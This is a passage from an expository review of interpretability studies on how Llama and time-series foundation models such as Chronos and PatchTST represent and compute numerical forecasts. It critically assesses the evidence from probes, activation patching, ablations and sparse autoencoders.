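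Over 10,000 lists, Llama's answers were off by 4.27 on average, with an R² (the share of the variation in the right answers that the predictions account for) of 0.9958. Chowdhury and colleagues call this strong performance. They don't compare it with a simple baseline, but one is easy to work out from the design of the lists.

The last-value baseline would answer 450 here and miss by 8, the size of the next step. If all 18 possible steps are equally common, its average error is

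$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7+8+9}{9} = \frac{45}{9} = 5.0$$

Llama's average error is therefore only about 15% smaller than that of a forecaster that ignores everything except the latest number.

The R² is even less impressive. It compares the squared errors with the variance of the right answers:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the right answers}}$$

The numbers in the lists lie between 0 and 999. If the right answers cover that range evenly, their variance is $(1000^2-1)/12$, or about 83,333. The baseline's mean squared error is $(1+4+9+\dots+81)/9$, or about 31.7, which gives

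$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{31.7}{83{,}333} \approx 0.9996$$

This is higher than Llama's score. Some lists have numbers near 100 and others near 900, so any answer close to the last number accounts for almost all the variation. The baseline would still score above 0.9958 if the right answers were spread evenly over only part of the full range, as long as that part was wider than about 300.

Llama thus does slightly better than the baseline on average error but worse on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. If the answers cover the full range evenly, Llama's mean squared error is about 350, so some of its answers must be far off. It might have been exactly right on about 95% of the lists and wrong by about 80 on the rest, or it might have missed most lists by a few units and a handful by several hundred. The share of exact answers would help to distinguish these cases, but Chowdhury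 and colleagues don't report it. They ran their patching experiments on 100 lists that Llama got exactly right, but we can't infer the share from that, because picking one of the 18 steps at random would get about 556 of the 10,000 lists right.

### Reading the step from hidden states

Chowdhury and colleagues fitted linear probes at two positions in each list to find out what information Llama encodes as it processes the list. In the example, one probe was trained to recover the step of −8 from the hidden state at 409, and the other to recover the number 450 from the hidden state at 450. They trained separate probes at every layer on 4,500 lists and tested them on another 500.

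The probe could read the step from about layer 7, where its R² rose above 0.8, and its accuracy stayed fairly steady up to layer 16. This R² is more informative than the one for Llama's answers, because the steps vary only between −9 and 9 and knowing the level of the list doesn't help to predict them. The last number was easiest to read in the early layers and became gradually harder after layer 8.

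Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that Llama computes first differences and stores them. The probe alone doesn't quite show that Llama does the subtraction, because a subtraction is a weighted sum, which a linear probe can compute itself. If an attention head had only copied 417 to the position of 409, the hidden state would contain both numbers, and the probe could subtract one from the other. It would need to read both numbers very precisely to recover a step of −8, though, so this explanation is possible but not especially likely.

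As a control, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to read each quantity from the other position, using one probe to look for the −8 at 450. (A caption in the paper instead describes the controls as probes trained on shuffled labels.) The control probes did badly, and their R² for the step was negative. They take this as confirmation that Llama stores each quantity at a specific position.

But a negative R² is weak evidence here, because each probe has 4,096 inputs and only 4,500 training examples. With so many inputs, it also fits accidental patterns in the training lists, which hurts it on new ones. If the hidden states were normally distributed, the probe's squared error on new lists would be about 11 times that of the best possible weighted sum. Suppose the best weighted sum at 450 could recover 90% of the variation in the step. The probe's R² would be about

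$$1 - 11 \times 0.1 = -0.1$$

The control could therefore fail even if most of the information were present. By the same arithmetic, the score at 409 understates the probe's success, because a probe can score above 0.8 despite this handicap only if the best weighted sum of the hidden state's values recovers about 98% of the variation.

### Moving the step into a list of 100s

Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Llama uses the step that the probe found. Their corrupted prompt was the number 100 written 29 times. While Llama processed it, they inserted two things from its run on the original list:

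- the hidden state at one position, such as 409, from a chosen layer up to the last
- the query vectors at the final comma, starting one layer later.

Adding the step of −8 to 100 gives 92, so they then measured how much the probability of 92 rose. They repeated this at nearly every position and with different starting layers. The probability rose clearly when the hidden state came from 409 and the patching started at about layer 14 or later.

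This is the best evidence in the study. The number 92 appears in neither prompt. A query affects only which positions an attention head reads from, so the −8 must have come from the hidden state at 409. The later layers combined it with the last number from a different list. The result also counts against the other method, adding 33 to 409, because that would not have made Llama more likely to predict 92. For these lists, the position of 409 holds information about the step that the later layers can use. The experiment doesn't show which of the proposed methods of addition they use.

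Patching can work better from layer 14 than from layer 7, even though probes could read the step from layer 7. Patching from layer 7 includes everything that patching from layer 14 includes, plus the activity in the layers between, so if it works less well, the additional activity must be interfering. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that this activity mixes information from the two lists and disrupts the calculation.

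The experiment doesn't show how Llama finds the −8, because the researchers took the finished query from the original run. To form that query, Llama would have to compare the latest step, +6, with the earlier steps and use the match to locate the number after it.

The score also favoured 409, because it counted only changes in the probability of 92. Inserting the hidden state at 417, which should hold the step of +6, might have raised the probability of 106 in Llama, but the score would have missed this. We would expect a peak at 409 if each position holds its own step, whether or not Llama can pick the right step.

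It is also unclear how often Llama works this way, because the traced lists were all ones it got right. That choice is reasonable, since a failed answer may contain no successful retrieval to trace. But Llama's average error is close to the baseline's, so the lists it got wrong matter too. On those, it may have found the wrong step, added the right step incorrectly or used some other method.

### How Llama might find the right step

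Chowdhury and colleagues studied the search further with a second patching experiment. For each attention head, they copied its output at the final comma in the original run into the run on the 100s and measured how much this raised the probability of 92. They then looked at where the head had attended in the original list. They gave a position a high importance score if influential heads attended to it strongly and took a large value vector from it.

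In the example, the five highest-scoring positions are those of 450, 436, 409, 444 and 417, in that order. These are roughly the numbers that the proposed method needs. The last step is the difference between 444 and 450, the same step occurred earlier at 417, and the step after it is at 409. The second stretch begins at 436.

This is better evidence about the search than the experiment with the supplied query, because Llama computed its own attention in the original run. But the score multiplies the effect of a whole head by its attention to each position, so a position can score highly even if the head gets the useful information from another. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the high score of the 436 as a sign that Llama detects the start of the repetition. The 436 could also stand out just because the jump before it, +20, is larger than any ordinary step in the list. Testing lists with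 a smaller jump would help to distinguish these explanations.

Their last experiment tried to determine whether Llama finds the step by locating the one that followed the earlier +6 or by locating the matching place in the repeated pattern. Llama encodes position in attention by rotating the queries and keys, but not the values, by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. The researchers therefore swapped the keys of 417 and 409 and left their values in place. A head whose query matches the key of 409 should then attend to 417, retrieve +6 and lead Llama to answer 456.

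The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more likely. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that position helps Llama find the step, but the step itself matters more. They suggest that the value at 409 must also encode that its step follows the latest one.

One problem with that explanation is that the value at 409 doesn't affect which tokens an attention head attends to. Later layers could still use the information in the value. Or some of the −8 may have reached the final comma by a route that the swap left intact, such as the comma after 409. The swap also can't cleanly separate position from content, because a key contains both. Changing the keys does shift Llama's prediction in the expected direction, but not far enough to change its top answer.

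Work on a different task makes it more plausible that a model can retrieve an operation as well as a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B worked sums whose answers were all one too high, followed by a new sum. Patching pointed to a few attention heads that may carry the operation "add one" from the examples to the new sum, where later layers could apply it. This retrieval problem is easier than Llama's, because every example contains the same operation, while Llama has to choose one step from 15 in the repeated lists.

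### Reading a forecast before the first digit

Llama 2 writes a forecast one digit at a time, so a number that starts with "4" could still become 4.2, 42 or 4210. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examines whether Llama-2-7B's hidden states contain the whole forecast before the model writes any of it.

The researchers gave the model series of 3 to 40 values as text, without rescaling them. The series came from sine waves, other simple functions and random noise. For each series, they sampled the next value 100 times from the model and calculated the mean and median. They also recorded the greedy forecast, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. They then trained probes to predict these three numbers from the hidden states at the final comma.

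The main difficulty for such a probe is that forecasts vary widely in size. A 10% error is 500 on a forecast of 5,000 but 0.05 on a forecast of 0.5. The squared errors are 250,000 and 0.0025, so a probe trained on squared error would learn almost entirely from the large numbers.

Piskorz and colleagues therefore divided the work between two small neural networks. The first estimates the power of ten, and the second estimates the number that multiplies it. For a forecast of 4,210, which is $4.21 \times 10^3$, the first network should choose 3 and the second should give 4.21. In practice, the first network gives a probability $p_k$ to each power $k$, and the second gives a multiplier $r_k$ for each. The probe combines the three most likely powers:

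$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k} p_k\, r_k\, 10^k$$

This worked much better than a single network with the same number of hidden units. Even on series with values between −1 and 1, it reduced the squared error by 33% to 42%, depending on the target. The same hidden states supported better estimates, so the single network's weaker results came from its design.

The probe identified the right power of ten in more than 90% of cases. Piskorz and colleagues give no baseline, and simply reusing the last value's power of ten might do well. If a series stays between 3,000 and 6,000, for example, almost any sensible forecast has the same power of ten as the last value.

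The errors on the series between −1 and 1 are more informative because they can be compared with baselines. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. The probe in the last row is the one trained to predict the mean of Llama's forecasts.

| Number to predict | Probe | Average of the series | Last value | Average of all training series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Llama's forecasts | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.260 |
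| Llama's greedy forecast | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.273 |
| Actual next value | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.123 | 0.345 |

The probe's predictions are much closer to Llama's forecasts than those of any baseline. The probe also predicts the actual next value about as well as Llama, whose mean over 100 forecasts has an error of 0.0555. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting smooth curves, has an error of 0.0717 when fitted to each series separately.

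The model uses the last hidden state at the final comma to choose the first token of the forecast, so some information about the forecast has to be present there. But a number between −1 and 1 starts with either a zero or a minus sign, so the first token reveals little about its size, and the probe must be getting information about later digits too. The input series have four decimal places, but the probe's mean squared error of 0.006 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08, so it recovers roughly the first decimal place of the forecast and little about the third or fourth.

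Piskorz and colleagues found similar results for four other models, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, though each needed its own probe. For the mean forecast, the squared errors were between 0.007 and 0.009. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for questions about world events, where most of a model's answer is settled before it writes any reasoning.

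### Reading the uncertainty

To predict the spread of Llama's 100 draws, Piskorz and colleagues trained a version of the probe on seven quantiles, the values below which a given share of the draws should fall. For a quantile $\tau$, the loss when the probe predicts $q$ and Llama draws $y$ is

$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, a prediction that is too low adds 19 times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when 95% of the draws fall below the prediction.

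The probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of Llama's draws, depending on the scale of the series, and its 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%. The predicted width of the middle half of the distribution also rose and fell with the actual width, so the probe was not just predicting the same width for every series.

These are averages over many series, so an interval that is too wide for one series can offset an interval that is too narrow for another. On the series between −1 and 1, the probe's estimate of the median was off by 0.05 on average, but its estimates of the 2.5% and 97.5% points were off by about 0.6. Those points are hard to measure because only two or three of the 100 draws lie beyond each, but the probe still estimates the centre of Llama's distribution much better than its edges.

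Reading a series and running the probe took 0.034 seconds, while drawing a single forecast took 1.59 seconds. The probe predicted the actual next value about as well as the mean of 20 to 25 draws from Llama. But the researchers had to draw 100 forecasts for each of tens of thousands of series to train it, and it predicts only one step ahead.

### New lengths and real data

If the probe has found a general way in which Llama represents forecasts, it should also work on series unlike its training data. Piskorz and colleagues trained one version of the probe only on series of 10 to 20 values and tested it on shorter and longer ones. Its intervals were only slightly less accurate than those of a probe trained on all lengths from 3 to 40, though the gap tended to widen for lengths further from the training range.

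Real data was a harder test. The researchers collected about 45,000 stretches from 31 public datasets on subjects such as births and air passengers. They compared three probes by how many of Llama's draws fell within the 90% interval:

| Training data | Share of draws in the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Other stretches from all 31 datasets | 88.5% |
| Real datasets not used in the test | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

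The drop from 88.5% to 82.1% is modest, so much of what the probe learns carries over to new subjects. The probe trained on synthetic series does much worse. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the range of sizes is the main reason. The real datasets contain forecasts as large as $10^{13}$, while the largest synthetic series stop at 10,000. The probe can choose only powers of ten that appeared in its training data, so it has no category for a forecast in the millions. Some of its failures may therefore come from this restriction, even if Llama represents large and small forecasts in much the same way.

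### Why a readable forecast doesn't reveal the method

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that much of the model's numerical reasoning happens while it reads the series, and that writing the digits mostly expresses a result it has already computed. Their results fit this view but don't show what the reasoning consists of. The main probe reads the last eight of Llama's 32 layers at the position where the model is about to write. We would expect to find the result there whether the model had copied an earlier value, added a step to the last one or averaged several similar stretches.

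They also trained probes on single layers from 16 to 32. For the greedy forecast, the later layers were the most informative, but the differences were small. Information about the mean was more concentrated, especially in layer 30. These probes show where the result is easiest to read, but not how the model computed it.

Some of the forecasting might happen in the probe. It is a neural network trained on tens of thousands of examples, and the test series came from the same families of functions as the training series. If the hidden states contain the recent values of the series, the probe could learn to predict the next value from them. Its prediction would then be close to Llama's whenever both were accurate.

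There is slight evidence for this. The probe trained to reproduce Llama's greedy forecast came slightly closer to the actual next value than the greedy forecast did (squared error 0.0652 versus 0.0668). The probe may just be smoothing out erratic forecasts. Piskorz and colleagues could have checked by training the same kind of probe on the numbers in the series alone. If that probe predicted Llama's forecasts equally well, the hidden states would have added nothing.

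The probing experiments also didn't alter the hidden states, so they don't show whether Llama generates the digits using the information that the probe found.

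## What has been found inside models trained on time series alone?

Researchers have intervened more heavily in models trained only on time series. They have removed whole layers, switched off individual features and edited hidden states to produce a chosen forecast.

### How values become vectors

Chronos rescales each series, then sorts the values into 4,096 bins. If each bin were 0.01 wide (an invented figure), rescaled values of 0.624 and 0.627 would become the same token and 0.631 would become the next one. Every value takes exactly one token, so Chronos avoids the problem Llama has with numbers from 1000 up, which take more than one. But like Llama, Chronos still has to learn from data which tokens are neighbours, such as those for bins 2,000 and 2,001.

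Chronos-T5-Large has 710 million parameters, with 24 layers in its encoder and 24 in its decoder. The encoder reads the history, and the decoder writes the forecast one bin at a time, using cross-attention heads to bring in information from the encoder.

Many other models cut the series into patches, which are short runs of neighbouring values, and turn each patch into one vector. Chronos-Bolt uses patches of 16 values, while TimesFM 2.5 and Toto use 32. PatchTST uses overlapping patches of 16 that start every eight values, so a history of 336 values becomes about 40 patches. It computes the vector for a patch $x$ as

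$$h = W x + p$$

where $p$ depends on the patch's position. Each entry of $h$ is thus a weighted sum of the 16 values, and no binning takes place. PatchTST isn't a foundation model, since researchers train a separate copy for each dataset.

### Which layers can a model lose?

In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) set the output of various components to zero in five models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai. They tested the effect on four of the models using GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 144,000 series. Chronos was too slow for this, so they tested it on simulated chaotic systems instead.

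All five models could still forecast after entire layers were removed, as long as those layers came from the middle. The first and last layers mattered most. In TimesFM 2.5, removing every attention head in layer 10 left the error almost unchanged on nearly all of the benchmark's 97 datasets, while removing the heads in layer 0 raised the error by at least 25% on almost all of them.

Bao and colleagues then removed many components at once:

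| Model | Removed | Increase in MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Toto | 29% of heads | 3.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads, 6 MLP layers | 4.2% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% of heads, 2 MLP layers | 6.1% |
| Toto | 43% of heads | 10.1% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% of heads, 6 MLP layers | 10.7% |

These increases are small for such large removals, but they aren't trivial, since the best and worst of the four specialised forecasters in GIFT-Eval-CTX differed by only about 2%.

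The choice of heads was important too. In example forecasts from TimesFM 2.5, removing randomly chosen heads destroyed the seasonal pattern, while removing the same number by a simple rule preserved it. The rule uses only the weights. A head compares positions through the product of its query and key matrices, and the singular values of this product, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, measure how strongly each direction counts in the comparison. The stable rank is

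$$\text{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02 because one direction dominates, while a matrix with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3. In several of the layers that the models could most easily spare, removing the heads with a high stable rank first worked better. However, Bao and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth.

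Other groups have found similar redundancy by comparing hidden states. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for runs of neighbouring layers with similar states. In the large version of Chronos, they found four, which together cover most of the layers. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) reports high similarity between layers in eight models. *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026) reports that the last of Chronos-2's 12 encoder blocks is clearly the least redundant, and that removing the most redundant block slightly improves the score. That improvement may be partly luck, because the score comes from the same six tasks that the researchers used to choose the block.

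A layer may contribute to forecasts and still look redundant, either because later layers compensate for its removal or because it matters only for certain kinds of series. *Less Is More* favours the second explanation and suggests that these models activate different parts of the network for different forecasting tasks. That explanation doesn't fit the heads in layer 10 of TimesFM 2.5 very well, since removing them did little harm on nearly every dataset, but it may apply to layers whose removal slightly increases the average error.

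### The heads behind copying

Chronos often forecasts by copying an earlier stretch of the series. Researchers had inferred this from its forecasts alone, and Bao and colleagues looked for the components responsible. Some cross-attention heads in the decoder are "sharp", attending to only a few points in the history at each step, while others are "diffuse" and spread their attention widely. As Chronos generates a forecast, the focus of a sharp head moves through the history one value at a time, as we would expect if the head were copying.

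Removing the diffuse heads left the copying intact, but removing a single sharp head ruined the forecasts for a monthly series and a chaotic system. These results are better evidence of copying than a resemblance between Chronos and a copying program, because they come from altering the model.

The evidence is still limited. Bao and colleagues show a few example forecasts rather than an average over many series, and the effect of removing sharp heads varied. In one example, Chronos's forecast settled into a flat line with or without the sharp head. In another, they had to remove six sharp heads (4% of the total) before the forecast lost its structure. A head could also be necessary for copying without determining what is copied. To test this, a researcher could redirect a sharp head to a different earlier stretch of the series and check whether Chronos then copies that stretch.

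Bao and colleagues also converted the decoder's hidden states into forecasts after each layer, as the logit lens does for GPT-2. After the early layers, Chronos gave weight to several possible continuations, including some that didn't join the end of the history. The middle layers changed these forecasts little, and the last layer narrowed them to one, whose main shape had been present since the first layer. The small effect of the middle layers fits the ablations, in which those layers mattered least.

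### Sparse features in Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six places in Chronos-T5-Large. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features and could use at most 64 of them to represent a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. To label the features, Mishra ran synthetic series with a known trend, season, level shift or amount of noise through Chronos and checked which features' activity correlated with each property. Only 17.2% of all features received a label.

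Mishra then ran 392 experiments, removing individual features from three encoder layers while Chronos forecast electricity transformer data. Layer 23 is the last encoder layer. Mishra scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

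| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Features tested | Median increase in CRPS | Largest increase | CRPS as features are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23 (larger run) | 59.8% | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

Removing any single tested feature made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that all the tested features are causally relevant and that those in the middle of the encoder matter most. The last layer has by far the most features with recognisable labels, including 1,439 for seasonality, yet removing 64 of its features together slightly improved the forecasts. In layer 11, the most common label is an upward level shift, with 1,024 features, while only 45 are labelled as seasonality. Mishra infers that on this data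 Chronos depends more on detecting sudden changes than on recognising cycles.

The results don't support all of this. In the larger run on layer 23, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But removing 200 features together left it unchanged. Both results make sense if the 2.37 comes from something common to all the runs, most likely the autoencoder. Mishra removes a feature by replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction minus that feature. If Mishra compared these runs with the untouched model, every change in CRPS includes the reconstruction error, which would also explain why all 392 were positive. Running the autoencoder without removing any features, and subtracting the resulting change from the others, would show whether this is the cause.

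The feature with the largest effect, in layer 11, raised the CRPS by 38.61 when Mishra removed it alone, but removing 64 features together brought the CRPS to only 25.32. Features could partly cancel one another out, or the score could be noisy, since it was computed from 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts each. Mishra describes the smaller runs as statistically limited.

The experiments also don't directly link sudden changes to the large effects. Mishra doesn't report a label for the most important feature, and chose which features to remove by the size of their output vectors, not by label. The evidence for change detection is that the same layer contains many features labelled as level shifts and that removing some of its features does great damage. Layer 11 also has fewer than ten features for downward shifts, which would be odd in a general detector of sudden changes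 and may reflect the labelling more than the layer. Which layer matters most depends on the measure, since the middle layer has the largest mean and maximum effects but the last layer has the largest median.

A crucial middle layer is also compatible with the finding that models can lose their middle layers, because the two kinds of experiment remove different things. Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the hidden state, whereas deleting a feature from the hidden state after layer 11 removes information that may have accumulated over all the layers so far. A hidden state can therefore contain essential information even where the nearest layers contribute little.

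*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also reports sparse features that match coherent temporal patterns. This is a weaker finding than showing that the features affect forecasts, especially since sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in untrained networks.

### How little the standard benchmarks require

The electrical transformer data in Mishra's experiments comes from ETT, a small collection that many forecasting papers use. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) examined how complex a model needs to be for ETT and four other common datasets. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders on language models.

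Yıldırım trained PatchTST with a single layer instead of the usual three. On the ETT datasets, the hidden state had only 16 entries and the MLP had 32 neurons. The single-layer model was about as accurate as the published three-layer version on weather and electricity data, but the gaps were wider on other datasets. On one of the four ETT datasets, its squared error at 336 steps was 0.384, 16% higher than the published version's 0.331. Yıldırım attributes such gaps mainly to the lack of tuning for each dataset.

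Yıldırım tested for superposition using autoencoders of different sizes on the MLP's neurons. If the neurons held many overlapping features, an autoencoder with more features should separate them better and preserve the forecasts better. But when Yıldırım replaced the neurons' activity with the reconstructions, the forecast errors differed by only 0.214% on average between autoencoders with four times as many features as neurons and those with half as many. The smaller autoencoder for ETT has just 16 features.

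Setting the MLP's neurons to zero raised the error in 28 of 32 tests, by as much as 131% on electricity data. The small autoencoders therefore preserved activity that affected the forecasts, and the model evidently worked without strong superposition in this layer. Yıldırım didn't examine the attention heads or the main hidden state.

A further experiment amplified the ten most active features fivefold. Yıldırım calls the resulting shift in the forecasts minimal. It averaged about 0.03 and was largest, at 0.061, on electricity data at 336 steps, where the model's average error was 0.262. If the shift and the error are on the same scale, as seems likely, the largest shift was nearly a quarter of the average error, which is modest but not negligible.

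Yıldırım concludes that forecasting the standard benchmarks may not require the rich internal features that language does, which would help to explain why simple linear models do so well on them. Mishra tested Chronos, a model with 710 million parameters, on data that a single narrow layer can forecast fairly well, so features that Chronos needs for harder series could easily look useless there. Bao's experiments are more informative because they use GIFT-Eval, which covers seven fields and series of very different lengths.

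### Attention or the MLP?

Even a simple PatchTST has to compute some properties of a patch that a linear probe can't recover from the patch's vector. A probe can recover the change from the first value to the last, because that is a weighted sum of the values, but not the variance, which depends on their squares. For example, the patches (1, 3) and (3, 1) have the same variance, but any weighted sum that measures the difference between the two values has opposite signs for them.

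In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) used this difference to identify which components do the computing. They trained linear probes on PatchTST's hidden states before and after each attention layer and each MLP, on eight datasets. At the start of the model, the probes predicted whether a patch rose or fell with at least 94.9% accuracy. For three properties that a weighted sum can't capture (variance, roughness, and how evenly the patch's energy is spread over frequencies), their accuracy was only 28% to 55%, compared with 25% for guessing.

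The first layer raised accuracy on these three by an average of 27 percentage points. The MLP contributed 3.2 times as much as attention. When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST without attention, its forecasts were only a few percent worse.

How much attention matters in forecasting depends partly on how the series is split into tokens. With one value per token instead of 16, the MLP's contribution almost vanished, and with two it returned. An MLP can compute a patch's variance from a vector that contains the whole patch, but a single value has no variance, so attention has to bring in neighbouring values first. In iTransformer, which turns each variable's entire history into one token, attention contributed more than the MLP.

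As Kim and Kim acknowledge, the probes don't show that PatchTST uses variance or roughness to forecast.

### Does a readable trend produce the right forecast?

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) probed each layer for seven concepts. Trends, level shifts and dependence on the previous value were readable in early layers, while the spread of the values and the points of sudden change became easier to read in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed timing were the hardest to read. Trends may be readable early because a slope is a weighted sum of the input values.

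*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such information by comparing what probes can read from a model with how its forecasts behave. Yang and colleagues generated pairs of 256-value histories with the same random noise and the same parameters except one, such as the slope. Each model then forecast 16 steps from both histories. Because they had generated the series themselves, Yang and colleagues knew how the two forecasts should differ.

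For each pair, the response score is

$$u = \frac{\langle \Delta\hat{y},\, \Delta y\rangle}{\lVert \Delta y\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta y$ is the correct difference between the two futures and $\Delta\hat{y}$ is the difference between the model's forecasts, each with its average subtracted. Suppose that a steeper slope should raise the next three values by 1, 2 and 3, and that a model raises its forecasts by 1, 1.5 and 2. After subtracting the averages, the correct difference is −1, 0, 1 and the model's is −0.5, 0, 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. A last-value forecast would shift by the same amount at every step and score 0.

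The table gives the scores for two of the parameters. "Readable" is the probe's correlation with the true value, divided by the correlation for an ideal estimator that is given the form of the series. Yang and colleagues also adjusted the response scores for what an ideal forecaster could achieve.

| Model | Slope: readable | Slope: response | Frequency: readable | Frequency: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
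| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Linear probes recovered the slope of the history almost perfectly from eight of the nine models, yet in three of these a steeper history led to a flatter or more steeply falling forecast. Damping a trend may be reasonable, but it doesn't explain a response in the wrong direction. TimesFM 3 responded to the slope almost exactly as it should, although the probe could barely recover it. The model presumably encodes the slope in a form that the probe can't detect, and using a small neural network instead of the linear probe didn't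 help.

Across 63 combinations of seven kinds of series and nine models, the median score was 0.98 for readability and 0.46 for response. The gap also appears in real data. When Yang and colleagues added a trend to ETT data, the typical response was again in the wrong direction. But a strong trend added to electricity and weather data produced responses of 0.89 and 0.71, so the result depends heavily on the background series.

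#### Editing the hidden state

Yang and colleagues next asked whether the later layers were capable of the right response. They calculated a small edit $v$ to the hidden state by solving

$$\min_v\ \lVert Jv - \Delta y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $J$ describes how small changes in the hidden state change the forecast, and $\lambda$ keeps the edit small. When they applied these edits, the median response rose to 1.00. The models could therefore produce the right forecasts from nearby hidden states, although changing the input hadn't led them there.

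The edits are less informative about how the models normally forecast. Yang and colleagues derived each edit from the desired answer, and there are many ways to change 16 numbers by editing a long hidden state. They use "causal" only for the effect of an edit and don't claim that the models use these directions. In a control, they shuffled the desired answers among the series. In 51 of the 63 combinations, the edits for the wrong answers fitted into as few dimensions as the edits for the right ones, so fitting into few dimensions isn't evidence of a special representation of slope or frequency.

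They attribute the weak responses to a difference in direction, since the change the input caused in the hidden state had a median cosine of only 0.028 with the required edit. But a low cosine was almost inevitable, because the edit by construction contains only directions that affect the forecast, and 99.6% of the squared length of the input's change lay in directions that don't. Even if the remaining 0.4% had pointed exactly the right way, the cosine would have been only about $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.06$. The finding that responses were weak or reversed doesn't depend on the cosine.

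Earlier experiments, including some by Wiliński and colleagues, had steered forecasts by changing hidden states. Yang and colleagues point out that such a change in a forecast shows that the hidden states influence it, but not that the change has the right size or shape.

The models hold information about trends and seasons, and editing their hidden states can produce the corresponding forecasts. Nobody in these studies has shown that a model normally uses a particular trend or season feature. The evidence for level shifts is even weaker and comes mainly from Mishra's labels. Yang and colleagues left level shifts out of their main comparison because they had no suitable ideal estimator.

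### Has anyone followed a prediction from input to output?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing a full path through a model, but the model is small and doesn't forecast. It has three layers with eight attention heads each, and it identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing a Japanese vowel from recordings of 25 time steps, with 97.6% accuracy.

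The experiment used two recordings of the same speaker. The model classified one with certainty and misclassified the other, giving the true speaker a probability of 0.11. Copying the first layer's attention activity from the correct run into the incorrect one raised this probability to 0.89, and copying only head 6 raised it to 0.79. When that head's output was copied one time step at a time, the 25 separate gains added up to 0.43, compared with a gain of 0.68 from copying the whole head. The time steps therefore have a joint effect that doesn't show up when they are tested individually.

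Kalnāre and colleagues used such results to draw graphs that lead from time steps through heads to the predicted speaker. The graphs show where helpful activity entered the model, but not what the heads computed from the sound. They are also based on only one main pair of recordings, with a second pair as a check.

The studies of time-series models each explain a different part of how a model produces a forecast. Bao and colleagues identify heads that Chronos needs for copying, but they don't show how those heads find the stretch to copy. Kim and Kim locate where PatchTST computes the variance of a patch, but not what happens to it afterwards. None of these studies traces a single forecast through every step, the way Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to trace addition in GPT-J.

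### What carries over to models trained on text

The roles of components in PatchTST probably don't carry over to Llama. The MLP can do most of the computation in PatchTST only because each token contains several values, whereas a token in a language model holds at most one value and sometimes only a single digit. The roles probably don't carry over to Chronos either, because it also has one value per token.

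Findings about specific layers and features don't carry over to language models either. Chronos learned its bins from time series, so its features for level shifts may not have counterparts in a language model, which learned numbers from text such as prices and page references. Both kinds of model may have redundancy in their middle layers, but researchers would have to measure it in each.

The copying heads are a better candidate, since cross-attention in Chronos and self-attention in Llama both weight earlier positions by how well queries match keys. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) offers some evidence from a model trained first on text. Each of 476 components was removed in turn, and the loss was measured on periodic time series. The two that mattered most were an attention head and the MLP in layer 1. Removing the head raised the loss by 4.50, removing the MLP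 raised it by 5.75, and removing both raised it by 15.50, about 50% more than the sum of the two separate increases.

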